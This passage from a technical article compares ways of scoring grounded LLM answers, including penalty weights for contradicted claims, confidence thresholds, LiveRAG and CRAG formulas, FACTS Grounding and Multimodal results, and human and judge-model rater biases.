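| Share supported | Supported claims divided by all claims | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Signed average | Average of +1 for supported, 0 for unsupported and −1 for contradicted | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| All supported | 1 if the source supports every claim, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None contradicted | 1 if the source contradicts no claim, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the first rule, which FActScore uses, deleting D or E improves the score by the same amount. Deleting D raises the signed average by 0.35, while deleting E raises it by only 0.10.

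The pass-or-fail rules lose most of this detail. If every claim must have support, as in the FACTS Grounding test, deleting D doesn't change the result because E still makes the answer fail. E has no effect under the rule against contradictions. An answer made up entirely of invented claims would pass that rule as long as the source contradicts none of them, and so would an empty answer. The contradict rate in TREC BioGen has a similar weakness.

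Requiring support for every claim also makes long answers more likely to fail. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of passing.

In the signed average, a contradicted claim costs exactly as much as a supported claim earns. A more flexible score lets the evaluator choose the cost. For an answer with S supported claims and C contradicted ones,

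score = S − w × C,

where w is the penalty weight. The refund answer scores 3 − w, so it breaks even at a weight of 3.

### The confidence that a penalty weight requires

Suppose a model could add a claim that the source either supports, with probability p, or contradicts, with probability 1 − p. Adding it changes the expected score by

p − w(1 − p) = p(1 + w) − w.

This is positive when

p > w / (1 + w).

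To score highly, a model should therefore state the claim only if its confidence exceeds that threshold. The table gives the threshold for four weights, along with the expected gain from a claim with an 80% chance of being supported.

| Penalty weight | Confidence needed | Expected gain at p = 0.80 | Score of the refund answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 |
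| 9 | 0.90 | −1.00 | −6 |

A model can respond to a high weight by staying silent or by being less specific. If it is 80% sure that the fee is 10 euros and 99% sure that there is a fee, then at a weight of 9 it should mention the fee and leave out the amount. At a weight of 3 it should give the amount.

The threshold is valid only if every claim is either supported or contradicted, but claims can also be unsupported, and the score above doesn't penalise those. Suppose the source probably doesn't mention payment times, and a model's guess at one has a 10% chance of being supported, a 2% chance of being contradicted and an 88% chance of being unsupported. Even with a weight of 3 on contradictions, the guess gains 0.10 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.04 points on average. A penalty on contradictions alone therefore does little to discourage invention. Deducting half a point for each unsupported claim would turn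 the average gain into a loss of 0.40 points. Some such deduction seems necessary wherever an invented detail could do harm, as with the children's dose in the medicine leaflet discussed earlier.

### Telling the model what an error costs

The same threshold appears in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue there that models keep hallucinating partly because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only raise the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

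They propose stating a confidence target t in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This penalty is the formula above solved for w, so a target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 and a target of 0.9 gives 9. For a target of 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses 3.

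The later paper also tests how the penalty changes which system looks better. The researchers put 4,326 short factual questions to four models from 2025 and tried a simple way of reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered the share of correct answers from 71% to 61%, but with a penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

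These figures imply that 28% of answers are wrong without the check and 9% with it. The two versions would tie at a penalty w of about 0.5, where 0.71 − 0.28w equals 0.61 − 0.09w. At a penalty of 3, the unchecked version would score −0.13 and the checked one 0.34. An evaluator who thinks a wrong answer does about half as much harm as a right one does good should have little preference between the two, and anyone who thinks it does more harm than that should choose the check.

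Those scores come from prompts that did not mention any penalty. When the prompt explained the scoring, GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 without the consistency check. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero without the check, which is worse than answering "I don't know" every time. Models can evidently adjust to a stated penalty, but these were too confident to adjust enough. Training can also fail to teach the adjustment. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier method meant to make models follow stated targets did not make them behave differently at different targets.

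Kalai and colleagues explain why a test is fairer when the prompt states the penalty. If the prompt omits it, a cautious model and a bold one may each suit some users, but the hidden penalty determines which scores higher. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust its caution to match. The drawback, they acknowledge, is that real users rarely specify how sure they want an answer to be.

These experiments test whether single short answers are true, with no source document. The same arithmetic applies to the claims in a grounded answer, with support in place of truth. Kalai and colleagues show that a penalty of 3 is equivalent to giving 75% credit for abstaining and nothing for an error, but this works only because each question offers exactly one opportunity to abstain. A long answer leaves out countless claims, and an evaluator can't give credit for each of them, so the penalty has to apply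 to the claims the model does make.

### Adding up claims or averaging them

The threshold w/(1 + w) holds only when the evaluator adds up the points. Many scores, including the signed average, divide by the number of claims. Suppose an answer has n claims with an average value of m, and the model could add one more claim with an expected value of v. The average changes by

(nm + v)/(n + 1) − m = (v − m)/(n + 1).

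The new claim helps only if it is worth more than the current average. A positive value is not enough.

Take the refund answer without D, which has four claims and a signed average of 0.75. A new claim with an 80% chance of support and a 20% chance of contradiction is worth 0.60 on average. It would raise a summed score by 0.60, but it lowers the average by 0.03. To raise the average, the claim would need

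p > (m + w) / (1 + w),

which is 0.875 here instead of 0.50. As the answer gets better, the requirement gets stricter. An answer that says only "There is a fee" already has the maximum average of 1, and no further claim can improve it. A model that maximises an average should therefore state the claim it is surest of and stop.

In a bad answer, by contrast, adding unsupported claims raises the average. An answer containing only D would average −1, and adding the unsupported claim E would raise that to −0.5. An averaged penalty is therefore weakest in long, rambling answers, where a reader is also most likely to miss the error.

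Adding up points avoids both effects but favours long answers, since every trivial true claim earns another point. The filter by Jiang and colleagues, which drops repeated and obvious claims, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A more thorough remedy is for the evaluator to decide in advance which facts a good answer needs. The number of available points is then fixed, and a model gains nothing from padding or silence.

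### The LiveRAG formulas

The LiveRAG Challenge used such a list, together with a signed average. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) ran this competition for SIGIR 2025, an information retrieval conference. Twenty-five teams each answered 500 questions within two hours, using a collection of 15 million web documents. Every team had to generate its answers with Falcon3-10B-Instruct, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged them. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) give formulas for three measures in *SIGIR 2025*, their report on the competition.

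The first measure is coverage. Each question came with a reference answer, which a language model had written from one or two documents in the collection. The judge split the reference answer into claims and sorted them into direct claims, which answer the question, useful claims, which help to answer it, and useless ones. It then gave each direct or useful claim +1 if the team's answer entailed it, −1 if the answer contradicted it and 0 otherwise. The formula is

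coverage = 0.7 × (average over direct claims) + 0.3 × (average over useful claims).

If there are no useful claims, the direct ones get the full weight.

Suppose the reference answer about refunds has two direct claims, that refunds are available within 30 days and that the request must come before departure, and one useful claim, that the fee is 10 euros. The refund answer entails the 30 days and the fee but contradicts the rule about departure. Its coverage is

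0.7 × (1 − 1)/2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

Without D it would be 0.65, and with the correct rule in place of D it would be 1. A wrong statement about departure loses as much as a right one gains, so the penalty weight is 1 and guessing has a positive expected gain when confidence is above 50%.

The weights apply to the groups, so single claims can end up with odd weights. If a reference answer has seven direct claims and one useful one, each direct claim is worth 0.1 and the useful claim 0.3. Contradicting a helpful side remark is then penalised three times as heavily as contradicting part of the actual answer.

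A coverage score of −1 for a claim also doesn't necessarily mean that the answer contradicts its source. In a companion paper, *LiveRAG*, Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) warn that other documents in the collection may offer better answers than the reference, or contradict it. A team whose answer faithfully follows one of those documents would lose points, although the organisers removed problematic questions from the published dataset by hand.

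Relatedness measures how much of the answer concerns the question. The judge sorts the claims in the team's own answer in the same way, and

relatedness = direct claims / (direct claims + useless claims).

If A and D are direct and the other three are useful, the refund answer scores 2/2 = 1. The contradicted claim D counts in the answer's favour because relatedness doesn't measure whether a claim is right. Adding the useless claim "The company sells tickets" would lower the score to 0.67.

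Correctness is the harmonic mean of coverage and relatedness. The refund answer scores 0.46, or 0.79 without D. But a harmonic mean is a poor choice for values that can be negative. With a relatedness of 1, it is −2 when coverage is −0.5, and it falls without limit as coverage approaches −1. The organisers put the results on a scale from −1 to 2, but they do not explain in their report how they dealt with negative coverage.

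The third measure, faithfulness, compares the answer with the passages that the team gave its model. It is the one closest to source agreement. The judge labels each claim in the answer +1, 0 or −1 against each passage, keeps the highest of these labels for the claim, and averages over the claims:

faithfulness = (sum over claims of the highest label from any passage) / (number of claims).

Keeping the highest label makes sense for support, because one supporting passage is enough, but it also lets a single neutral passage cancel the penalty for a contradiction. The penalty can therefore depend on how a program splits the page. If the refund policy is one passage, D gets −1 and the answer scores 0.40. If each of the policy's three sentences is a separate passage, D gets 0 from the sentences about the 30 days and the fee, and −1 from the sentence about departure. The highest label is 0, so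 the answer scores 0.60, the same as its share of supported claims.

An evaluator could instead give a claim −1 whenever some passage contradicts it and none supports it. The organisers' rule has the advantage of protecting against false alarms. If a judge wrongly reports a contradiction for 2% of neutral passages, and makes these mistakes independently, a claim compared with ten neutral passages has an 18% chance of at least one false contradiction. It is probably better to find the passages relevant to the claim first and then count a contradiction from any of them.

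Two limits on the judging also affected the penalty. To save money, the organisers evaluated only the first 300 words of each answer, so contradictions after that point were not penalised. They checked faithfulness against only the first ten passages. Most teams used between three and ten, but one used 50, so the judge would have missed any support in the other 40.

### Team scores that do not fit the formula

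Two teams scored below −0.9, though strongly negative scores should be almost impossible under this formula. An average of −0.91 would require at least 91% of a team's claims to contradict every passage the judge considered. The table shows both teams with some others from the leaderboards in SIGIR 2025's *Challenge Overview* (2025).

| Team | Session | Rank | Correctness (−1 to 2) | Faithfulness (−1 to 1) |
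|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMIT-ADMS | 1 | 1 of 12 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| BagBag | 1 | 6 of 12 | 0.69 | −0.91 |
| UniClustRAG | 1 | 7 of 12 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Gravitational Lens | 1 | 12 of 12 | 0.38 | −0.99 |
| Magikarp | 2 | 1 of 13 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| AugmentRAG-TUD | 2 | 13 of 13 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Carmel and colleagues attribute one of the negative scores to a team that cut its passages too aggressively. The team is presumably BagBag, since they say elsewhere that it truncated and summarised its passages. But removing text from a passage mostly leaves claims unsupported, and the formula gives unsupported claims 0.

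Missing passages could explain some scores. A participant asked whether a team could submit an answer with an empty list of passages, and Orensomekh replied for the organisers in *Challenge FAQ* that this would count against the team. The formula is undefined for an empty list, so the organisers would have had to choose a value, and −1 is a natural choice.

The most likely explanation for BagBag is that −1 sometimes meant "no support". Under the scoring rules that the organisers first announced, in TII's *Challenge Details*, an answer earned 1 for faithfulness if the passages supported all of it, 0 if they supported part of it and −1 if they supported none of it. *RAGtifier* (2025) used the same meanings in a prompt for a judge model. If the official judge did something similar, a team whose shortened passages no longer supported its answers would score close to −1 even if those answers contradicted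 nothing. Whatever the cause, a score near −1 on this leaderboard is not good evidence that a team's answers contradicted their sources.

A penalty has little effect if the ranking leaves it out, and the leaderboards rank teams by correctness alone. BagBag finished one place above UniClustRAG because its correctness was 0.009 points higher, although its faithfulness was 1.37 points lower. AugmentRAG-TUD had nearly the best faithfulness in its session but came last. The organisers considered faithfulness and a manual review when they chose the finalists, but the annotators graded coverage, relatedness and writing quality, not agreement with the passages.

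*TopClustRAG at SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (Bakagianni, Pavlopoulos and Likas, 2025) reports that UniClustRAG answered "I don't know" to 109 of the 500 questions and received zero on both measures for each of them. Its averages on the other 391 questions work out at 0.59 for faithfulness and 0.88 for correctness. Because the number of questions was fixed, abstaining could not raise the average the way leaving out a claim can. It helped only where an answer would probably have scored below zero.

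### Scoring whole answers on a short scale

The rules that TII first announced graded whole answers, using the three-step scale for faithfulness and a four-step scale for relevance. The relevance scale gave 2 for a correct answer with no irrelevant content, 1 for a useful answer with some irrelevant content, 0 for no answer and −1 for a response that fails to answer the question.

Such scales are easy to explain and need only one judgement per answer, but they don't distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones. On the announced faithfulness scale, the refund answer gets 0 because the source supports only part of it. It would still get 0 without claim D, because claim E is also unsupported. An answer gets −1 whether all its claims contradict the source or all are unsupported.

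*CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for systems that answer from retrieved text, uses a similar scale but penalises incorrectness rather than disagreement with the source. It gives 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one, and averages these scores over all questions. An answer counts as incorrect if it gives wrong or irrelevant information, whatever the retrieved text contains.

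The reward for a good answer affects when a system should guess as much as the penalty for a bad one does. On *CRAG*'s scale, a system that can give either a perfect answer or an incorrect one should answer if it is more than 50% sure. If the best it can manage is an acceptable answer, it needs to be more than 67% sure, since 0.5p must exceed 1 − p, where p is the probability that the answer is acceptable. The scale that TII announced also gives −1 to a failed answer, but it gives 2 points to a fully correct one, so a system should answer if it is more than 33% sure.

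*CRAG* also lets the grader judge how serious an error is. An acceptable answer may contain minor errors that do not harm its usefulness. If the refund answer misspelled the name of a form, it could still earn 0.5. D makes the answer incorrect, because a passenger who follows it may lose the refund. The grader's judgement of one error can therefore change the score by 1.5 points, from 0.5 to −1.

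### Weighting claims by severity and importance

A claim-based score can also account for harm by giving each contradiction its own penalty. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for a lift. They also note that the direction of an error can matter, since overestimating the lift's limit is more dangerous than underestimating it.

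Supported claims also differ in value. Suppose a claim earns i points if the source supports it, where i is its importance, and costs s points if the source contradicts it, where s is its severity. Stating it then pays when

p > s / (i + s).

Only the ratio of severity (s) to importance (i) affects the threshold. A minor detail with an importance of 1 and a severity of 3 requires 75% confidence, and so does a central fact with an importance of 3 and a severity of 9. To make a model more careful about a dangerous fact, an evaluator has to raise the fact's severity proportionally more than its importance. LiveRAG's coverage formula gives a direct claim more weight than a useful one in most answers, but this increases the reward and the penalty equally, so the threshold is 50% for every claim.

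Translation assessors have long graded errors by severity. In the widely used Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework, a reviewer grades each error as minor, major or critical. One common set of penalties is 1, 5 and 25 points. If a supported claim earns 1 point, these penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of 50%, 83% and 96%.

Translation scores of this kind only subtract points, so an evaluator who borrows the weights still has to decide how a minor error compares with a correct statement. The ratio of 1 to 5 to 25 only sets the weights of errors relative to one another. If the evaluator keeps the ratio but deducts 0.2 points for a minor error, the thresholds are 17%, 50% and 83%. The refund answer would then lose 1 point for D as a major error, compared with 5 points under the original weights.

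Some medical scales rank errors by harm. The index of the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention has nine categories, from A (circumstances that could lead to an error) to I (an error that may have contributed to a patient's death). These categories depend largely on what happened to the patient. Someone grading a chatbot's answer usually has no outcome to look at, so they must estimate what a reader would do with the claim, how likely harm would be and how severe it could be. If the answer gives a wrong dose, the text may not show whether it would reach a pharmacist, who would notice the error, or a parent, who would give the dose at home.

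### Who sets the weights

Different people and programs set the weights in the examples above. The LiveRAG organisers set the weights at 0.7 and 0.3, but a language model decided which claims were direct. In *CRAG*, the grader decides whether an error is minor. Kalai and colleagues would ideally base penalties on real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They prefer a threshold stated in the prompt, even if it is arbitrary.

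That is a good argument for a general benchmark, whose designers can't know who will use the model. It is weaker for a single company's chatbot, because the company knows the application and the users and can estimate the costs. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages for one contradicted claim. Suppose that a correct answer about bereavement fares saves the airline a C$10 phone call, and that each wrong answer leads to an award of that size. The penalty weight would be about 65, and the chatbot should state the rule only if it is more than 98% sure. Otherwise it should link to the policy page. Many customers would not act on a wrong answer or would not claim, so the airline's own costs would justify a lower weight. A weight based on the customers' losses could be higher than one based on the airline's, which is a reason not to let the company alone choose the weight.

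Setting weights in advance for types of claim is probably more consistent than grading each error as it turns up. A company could deduct 9 points for each error about eligibility or deadlines, 3 for each error about amounts and 1 for any other error. The grader then only has to recognise what a claim is about. D concerns a deadline, so the refund answer loses 9 points for it and scores −6.

Disagreement between graders can otherwise have a large effect. With the translation weights, the refund answer scores 3 − 5 = −2 if a grader considers D a major error and 3 − 1 = 2 if the grader considers it minor. Graders may also disagree about the label itself, as the experts in the SciHal competition often did. If one grader thinks the source supports a claim and another doesn't, only the second will give it a severity grade. Carmel and colleagues do not report how often people would agree with their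 judge about which claims are direct, useful or useless, so the reliability of LiveRAG's importance weights is unknown.

High weights magnify labelling mistakes too. If an answer has ten supported claims and a checker wrongly labels one of them contradicted, the score falls from 10 to 8 at a weight of 1, but from 10 to 0 at a weight of 9. A person should therefore confirm the label for a severe error before the penalty applies. Calculating the scores with several sets of weights also helps. If two systems swap ranks when the weight for deadlines rises from 3 to 9, the choice between them depends on how harmful a wrong deadline is, and a published comparison should include both results.

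## Weighing factual errors against the rest of the answer's quality

A model can avoid factual errors by saying very little. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked to summarise the main reasons why a company's revenue fell and replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This answer agrees fully with its source but does not address the request. Penalties for contradicted or unsupported claims cannot lower the answer's score, so an evaluator also has to measure coverage and decide how much weight to give it.

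Rewarding a model only for factuality can make its answers less complete. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trained models with several different rewards. When the reward counted only factuality, one model's grounding accuracy rose from 0.242 to 0.473, but its coverage of a checklist for good answers fell from 0.231 to 0.139, and it made about 15 claims per answer instead of 21. A second model, Qwen3-4B, became more accurate under the same reward without losing coverage, so the loss is not inevitable. An evaluator who measures only accuracy cannot tell whether coverage fell.

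### Five ways to combine agreement and coverage

Suppose a full answer to a question about refunds needs ten facts from the company's policy. Answer P makes four claims, all supported by the source, and each gives a different one of the ten facts. Answer Q makes 15 claims. The source supports 12 of them, and these give nine of the ten facts. P therefore has an agreement of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.4, while Q has an agreement of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.9.

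| Rule | P | Q | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of agreement and coverage | 0.70 | 0.85 | Q |
| Harmonic mean | 0.57 | 0.85 | Q |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.80 | Q |
| Gate: coverage if the source supports every claim, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0 | P |

The first three rules differ in how much a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other. An answer of supported but irrelevant remarks, with an agreement of 1 and a coverage of 0, has an average of 0.50 but a harmonic mean and minimum of 0. Under the gate, even full coverage cannot make up for a single bad claim.

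A weighted average lets the evaluator choose how much agreement matters:

score = λ × agreement + (1 − λ) × coverage,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. P scores 0.4 + 0.6λ and Q scores 0.9 − 0.1λ, so P comes out ahead only if λ is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. The evaluator would have to consider agreement more than two and a half times as important as coverage. With a weighted harmonic mean, λ would have to exceed 0.85, because that rule punishes P's low coverage more heavily.

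With equal weights, Q would still win if its agreement were much lower. If Q's coverage stays at 0.9, P scores higher only when Q's agreement falls below 0.50 for the average, 0.42 for the harmonic mean or 0.40 for the minimum. An evaluator who uses one of these rules because it seems balanced may not realise that it can favour an answer in which half the claims are bad.

Agreement also treats all bad claims alike. If the source contradicts all three of Q's bad claims, the signed average from the previous section gives Q 0.6 instead of 0.8. Averaging that with coverage gives 0.75, so Q still scores higher than P's 0.70, even if one of the three is the false claim that passengers can request a refund after departure.

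The choice of rule can also change how trained models compare. *From Refuse to Richness* reports scores for two versions of Qwen3-4B, one rewarded only for coverage and the other for both coverage and grounding accuracy. According to one of the two judge models, the first version has a grounding accuracy of 0.082 and a coverage of 0.421, while the second has 0.161 and 0.342. Both versions average 0.25, but their harmonic means are 0.14 and 0.22, so the harmonic mean ranks the version with fewer errors higher.

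### Using length in place of coverage

Measuring coverage requires a list of the facts a good answer needs, and open-ended requests rarely come with one. Two common measures count claims instead.

The code that Min and colleagues released for FActScore includes a length penalty. If an answer has *n* claims and *n* is below a threshold γ, normally 10, the code multiplies the share of supported claims by

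exp(1 − γ/n).

Answers with ten or more claims keep their full score. P has four claims, so its score falls from 1.0 to 0.22, while Q keeps its 0.80. The five-claim refund answer from the first section drops from 0.60 to 0.22.

The penalty is easy to compute, but it doesn't depend on the question. An answer with ten claims loses no points even if the reader needed 30 facts. An answer with two claims keeps less than 2% of its score, even if those claims fully answer a narrow question.

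*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced the SAFE pipeline, proposed a measure called F1@K. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer, N the number of claims without support, and K the number of supported claims that a reader is assumed to want. Then

precision = S / (S + N),

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K,

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two.

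An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The paper used two values of K: 64, the median number of facts in the models' answers, and 178, the maximum.

| K | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

P wins only if the reader wants fewer than five facts, so K works much like the weight λ. SAFE discards claims irrelevant to the question, which limits padding, but it does not check whether the remaining claims are the ones the reader most needs.

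F1@K is also surprisingly tolerant of guessing. Until an answer has K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (S + N + K).

Adding a claim that has a probability *p* of being supported raises the top of the fraction by 2*p* on average and the bottom by 1, so the expected score rises whenever *p* is greater than half the current score. With K at 10, adding any claim with more than a 29% chance of being supported would raise P's expected score. By comparison, the penalty weight of 3 in the previous section required 75% confidence. F1@K becomes much stricter once the answer has K supported claims, because a new claim then has to be roughly as reliable as the existing ones to raise the score.

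### The two tests in FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, the benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, requires an answer to pass each of its checks instead of averaging the scores. It has 1,719 prompts, and 859 are kept private to make it harder to tune a model to the test. Annotators wrote the requests to go with web documents that average 2,500 tokens. About 29% of the documents are medical and 22% legal, and the rest concern technology, finance or retail. Most requests ask the model to find facts or to find and summarise them.

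In the original version, three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) grade each answer. Each judge fails an answer if it contains even one claim that needs support from the document and lacks it. Greetings and similar remarks don't need support.

The judges also decide whether the answer sufficiently addresses the request, to catch evasive answers such as a summary of the pros and cons of wind energy that calls it renewable and clean but mentions only "some challenges". An answer is disqualified only if all three judges consider it inadequate.

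For each judge and each prompt, let g be 1 if the judge finds the answer fully grounded and 0 if not. Let e be 0 if all three judges reject the answer as evasive and 1 otherwise. The benchmark score is

score = average of g × e over all judges and prompts.

Q would score 0 because of its three bad claims. P would probably score 1, since it gives four specific facts and needs only one lenient judge to get that score. An answer with all ten facts and no errors could not score higher than 1. The benchmark therefore sets a minimum for coverage but gives no extra credit for exceeding it.

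The table shows how disqualifying evasive answers changed the scores of some of the models in the 2024 paper.

| Model | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% | −2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% | −2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% | −1.0 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% | −0.4 |

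Jacovi and colleagues describe the reduction as 1% to 5%, but the nine models' averages fell by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash in first place. The two were within a point of each other in both rankings, and the margins of error were about 1.8 points, so the swap is weak evidence of which model is better.

A small reduction in score does not show that a model was rarely evasive. Disqualification lowers the score only if a judge would otherwise have passed the answer, so it has less effect on a model with many ungrounded answers. The test also seems to miss most evasive answers. On a separate set of 450 answers, GPT-4o apparently caught only about 19% of those people had marked as inadequate, and a panel that must agree unanimously cannot catch more than its most lenient member.

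### Results since version 2

*The FACTS Leaderboard* presented version 2 of the benchmark in December 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges and revised judging instructions. It also made the benchmark part of a suite with three others, which test answers about images, answers from memory and answers found through web search. The overall FACTS Score is the average of the four benchmark scores.

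| Model | Grounding | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 52.0% |

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top four models come from the same two families as the judges, which is a reason for caution because models tend to favour their own outputs.

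Gemini 3 Pro still led the suite because it gained 13 points over its predecessor on questions answered from memory and 20 on web search. An average over different tests can hide a loss on one of them, just as an average of agreement and coverage can. A company that wants a chatbot to answer from its own documents should look at the grounding column, where Gemini 3 Pro ranks fourth.

Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, runs the leaderboard and keeps the private prompts, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 led on grounding with 76.17% as of 25 March 2026. The newsletter put the best overall score at 67.71%, below Gemini 3 Pro's 68.8% in December, so Kaggle may have rescored or removed some models in between. Developers have released stronger models since March.

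Google itself does not report the suite for every new model. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* gives a FACTS Score of 40.6%, but the results table in the card for its successor, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), has no FACTS score.

Other developers run the public prompts with their own choice of judges. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores from that panel cannot be compared with Kaggle's, even though the 860 prompts are the same. Scores from version 2 also cannot be compared with those from 2024, so the fall in the top score from 83.6% to 74.2% does not mean that models got worse.

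### FACTS Multimodal: errors and omissions measured separately

The suite's benchmark for images, FACTS Multimodal, has a different rule for additions. The source is an image and a list of facts that annotators wrote about it. The annotators marked a fact as essential if a satisfactory answer must contain it, and as non-essential otherwise. The benchmark has 711 public questions and 811 private ones.

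A judge model gives each answer a yes-or-no verdict on coverage and another on contradiction. An answer passes the coverage test if it includes the essential facts. When the researchers compared the judge with human raters, they set the cut-off at half of these facts. An answer passes the contradiction test if nothing in it conflicts with the listed facts, the image or common knowledge. It counts as accurate only if it passes both tests.

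Unlike FACTS Grounding, this benchmark lets a model add information missing from the source, as long as the addition contradicts nothing. That makes sense because many of its questions require knowledge from outside the image. In one example, the user shows a photograph of a locomotive and asks what it is and when it was introduced. The answer correctly identifies it as a Mexican engine, number 2203, but gives 1939 as the date for the locomotive's model line and 1945 for this engine. The annotators' date is 1949, so the answer fails both tests. The answer also includes the claim that the Mexican railway bought the engine in 1964, which is not among the listed facts. The judge did not cite that claim as a contradiction, whereas FACTS Grounding would fail an answer for an unsupported sale date.

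The separate verdicts show that models with similar accuracy can have different faults. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.7% of answers versus 58.8%) but passed the coverage check less often (59.9% versus 67.7%). Combining these figures with the accuracy scores gives the share of answers with each outcome.

| Outcome | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate: enough coverage and no contradiction | 46.9% | 44.1% |
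| Enough coverage, but a contradiction | 20.8% | 15.8% |
| No contradiction, but too little coverage | 11.9% | 20.6% |
| Both faults | 20.4% | 19.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro more often gave a full answer with an error in it, while GPT-5 more often left out something essential. The official accuracy score counts both failures equally. If an accurate answer earned one point and any answer with a contradiction lost *w* points, the two models would tie at a *w* of about 0.47, and GPT-5 would lead at any higher penalty. The 2.8-point gap in accuracy is smaller than the margin of error of about 3.5 points on each score, so accuracy alone does not clearly separate the models.

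In March 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro still led this leaderboard of 21 models with 46.86%, according to The Aggregate Digest. Scores are low partly because the rule is strict. One answer described a mural correctly on all four essential points, including the wall, the letters and their colours. It failed because it said the artist's name was in white text on the mural, when the name is in black text below the mural. A reader who wanted a description of the mural would hardly mind this error, but the answer scores zero, the same as one that misidentifies an animal.

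### How people and judge models weigh errors

Many evaluators skip formulas and ask a person or a judge model for one overall rating. The rater then decides how much a factual error matters, usually without stating the weight. Experiments suggest that raters often give errors too little weight.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) created deliberately flawed answers and had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare them. The raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Such raters would probably choose Q over P, and might still do so if more of Q's claims were false.

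*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reached a similar conclusion by comparing people's overall ratings of model answers with annotations of specific faults. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, while factual errors were not fully reflected in them. The researchers also had models write answers in a more or less assertive tone. Crowdworkers noticed fewer of the factual errors in assertive answers than expert annotators did.

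A rater is therefore less likely to notice an error stated in a confident tone, and may also like the answer better for sounding sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that people who compared answers to produce training data for chatbots were biased against expressions of uncertainty. A rater may thus rate "The money arrives within a week" above "The policy does not say when the money arrives", even though only the second statement agrees with the refund policy.

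These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Current judge models are much better at finding errors, but that does not settle how heavily a judge should count the errors it finds. Wu and Aji recommend rating accuracy separately from other qualities. Separate ratings made GPT-4's evaluations more sensitive to factual errors but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' evaluations. It is probably safer for human raters to check claims against the source before they rate the answer.

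### When to use a strict gate

A strict gate suits answers that people will act on without checking. Nine correct sentences don't help a patient who follows the wrong dose in the tenth, and an accurate account of the fees doesn't help a traveller who misses a refund deadline because the answer misstated it. In such cases Q is worse than P, provided that Q's errors concern something the reader relies on. A strict gate is also easy to explain, and it prevents developers from making up for more errors with longer answers.

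But a gate on errors alone can also be dangerous. A summary of a medicine leaflet may be fully supported by the leaflet and still omit the allergy warning. If P's six missing facts include the rule that passengers must make the request before departure, P could cost a customer as much as a false statement would. A high-stakes evaluation therefore needs a second gate for facts that the answer must contain. FACTS Multimodal has such a gate, based on essential facts, although a cut-off at half of them would be too low for safety warnings.

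A gate also magnifies the checker's mistakes, as a high penalty weight does. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims and its errors are independent, the gate will fail 33% of flawless answers with 20 claims. An average is much less sensitive, since one false alarm among 20 claims lowers agreement by only 0.05.

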